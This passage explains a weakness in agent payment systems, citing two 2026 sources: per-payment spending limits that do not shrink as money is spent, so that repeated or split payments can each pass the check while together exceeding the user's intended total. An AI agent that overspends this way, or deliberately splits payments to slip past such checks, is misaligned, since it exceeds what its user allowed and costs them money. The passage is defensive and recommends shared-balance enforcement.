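Payment software can have the same weakness. *AIP* (2026) describes a system in which one agent can give another signed permission to act, including a spending limit. The limit is fixed in the permission and does not fall as the agent spends, so under a 50-cent limit, ten payments of 40 cents could each pass the check and together cost $4. *AIP* leaves the surrounding software to enforce the total.

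*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same problem more generally. An agent can exceed the user's intended limit through a series of individually valid payments, by repeating a payment or splitting a large one. If agents respect limits on single purchases but lose track of totals, checking each payment separately guards against a mistake they already tend to avoid and misses the overspending they are more prone to. To limit total spending, an operator needs a harness or payment account that subtracts every purchase from a shared balance and refuses any purchase the balance can't cover.
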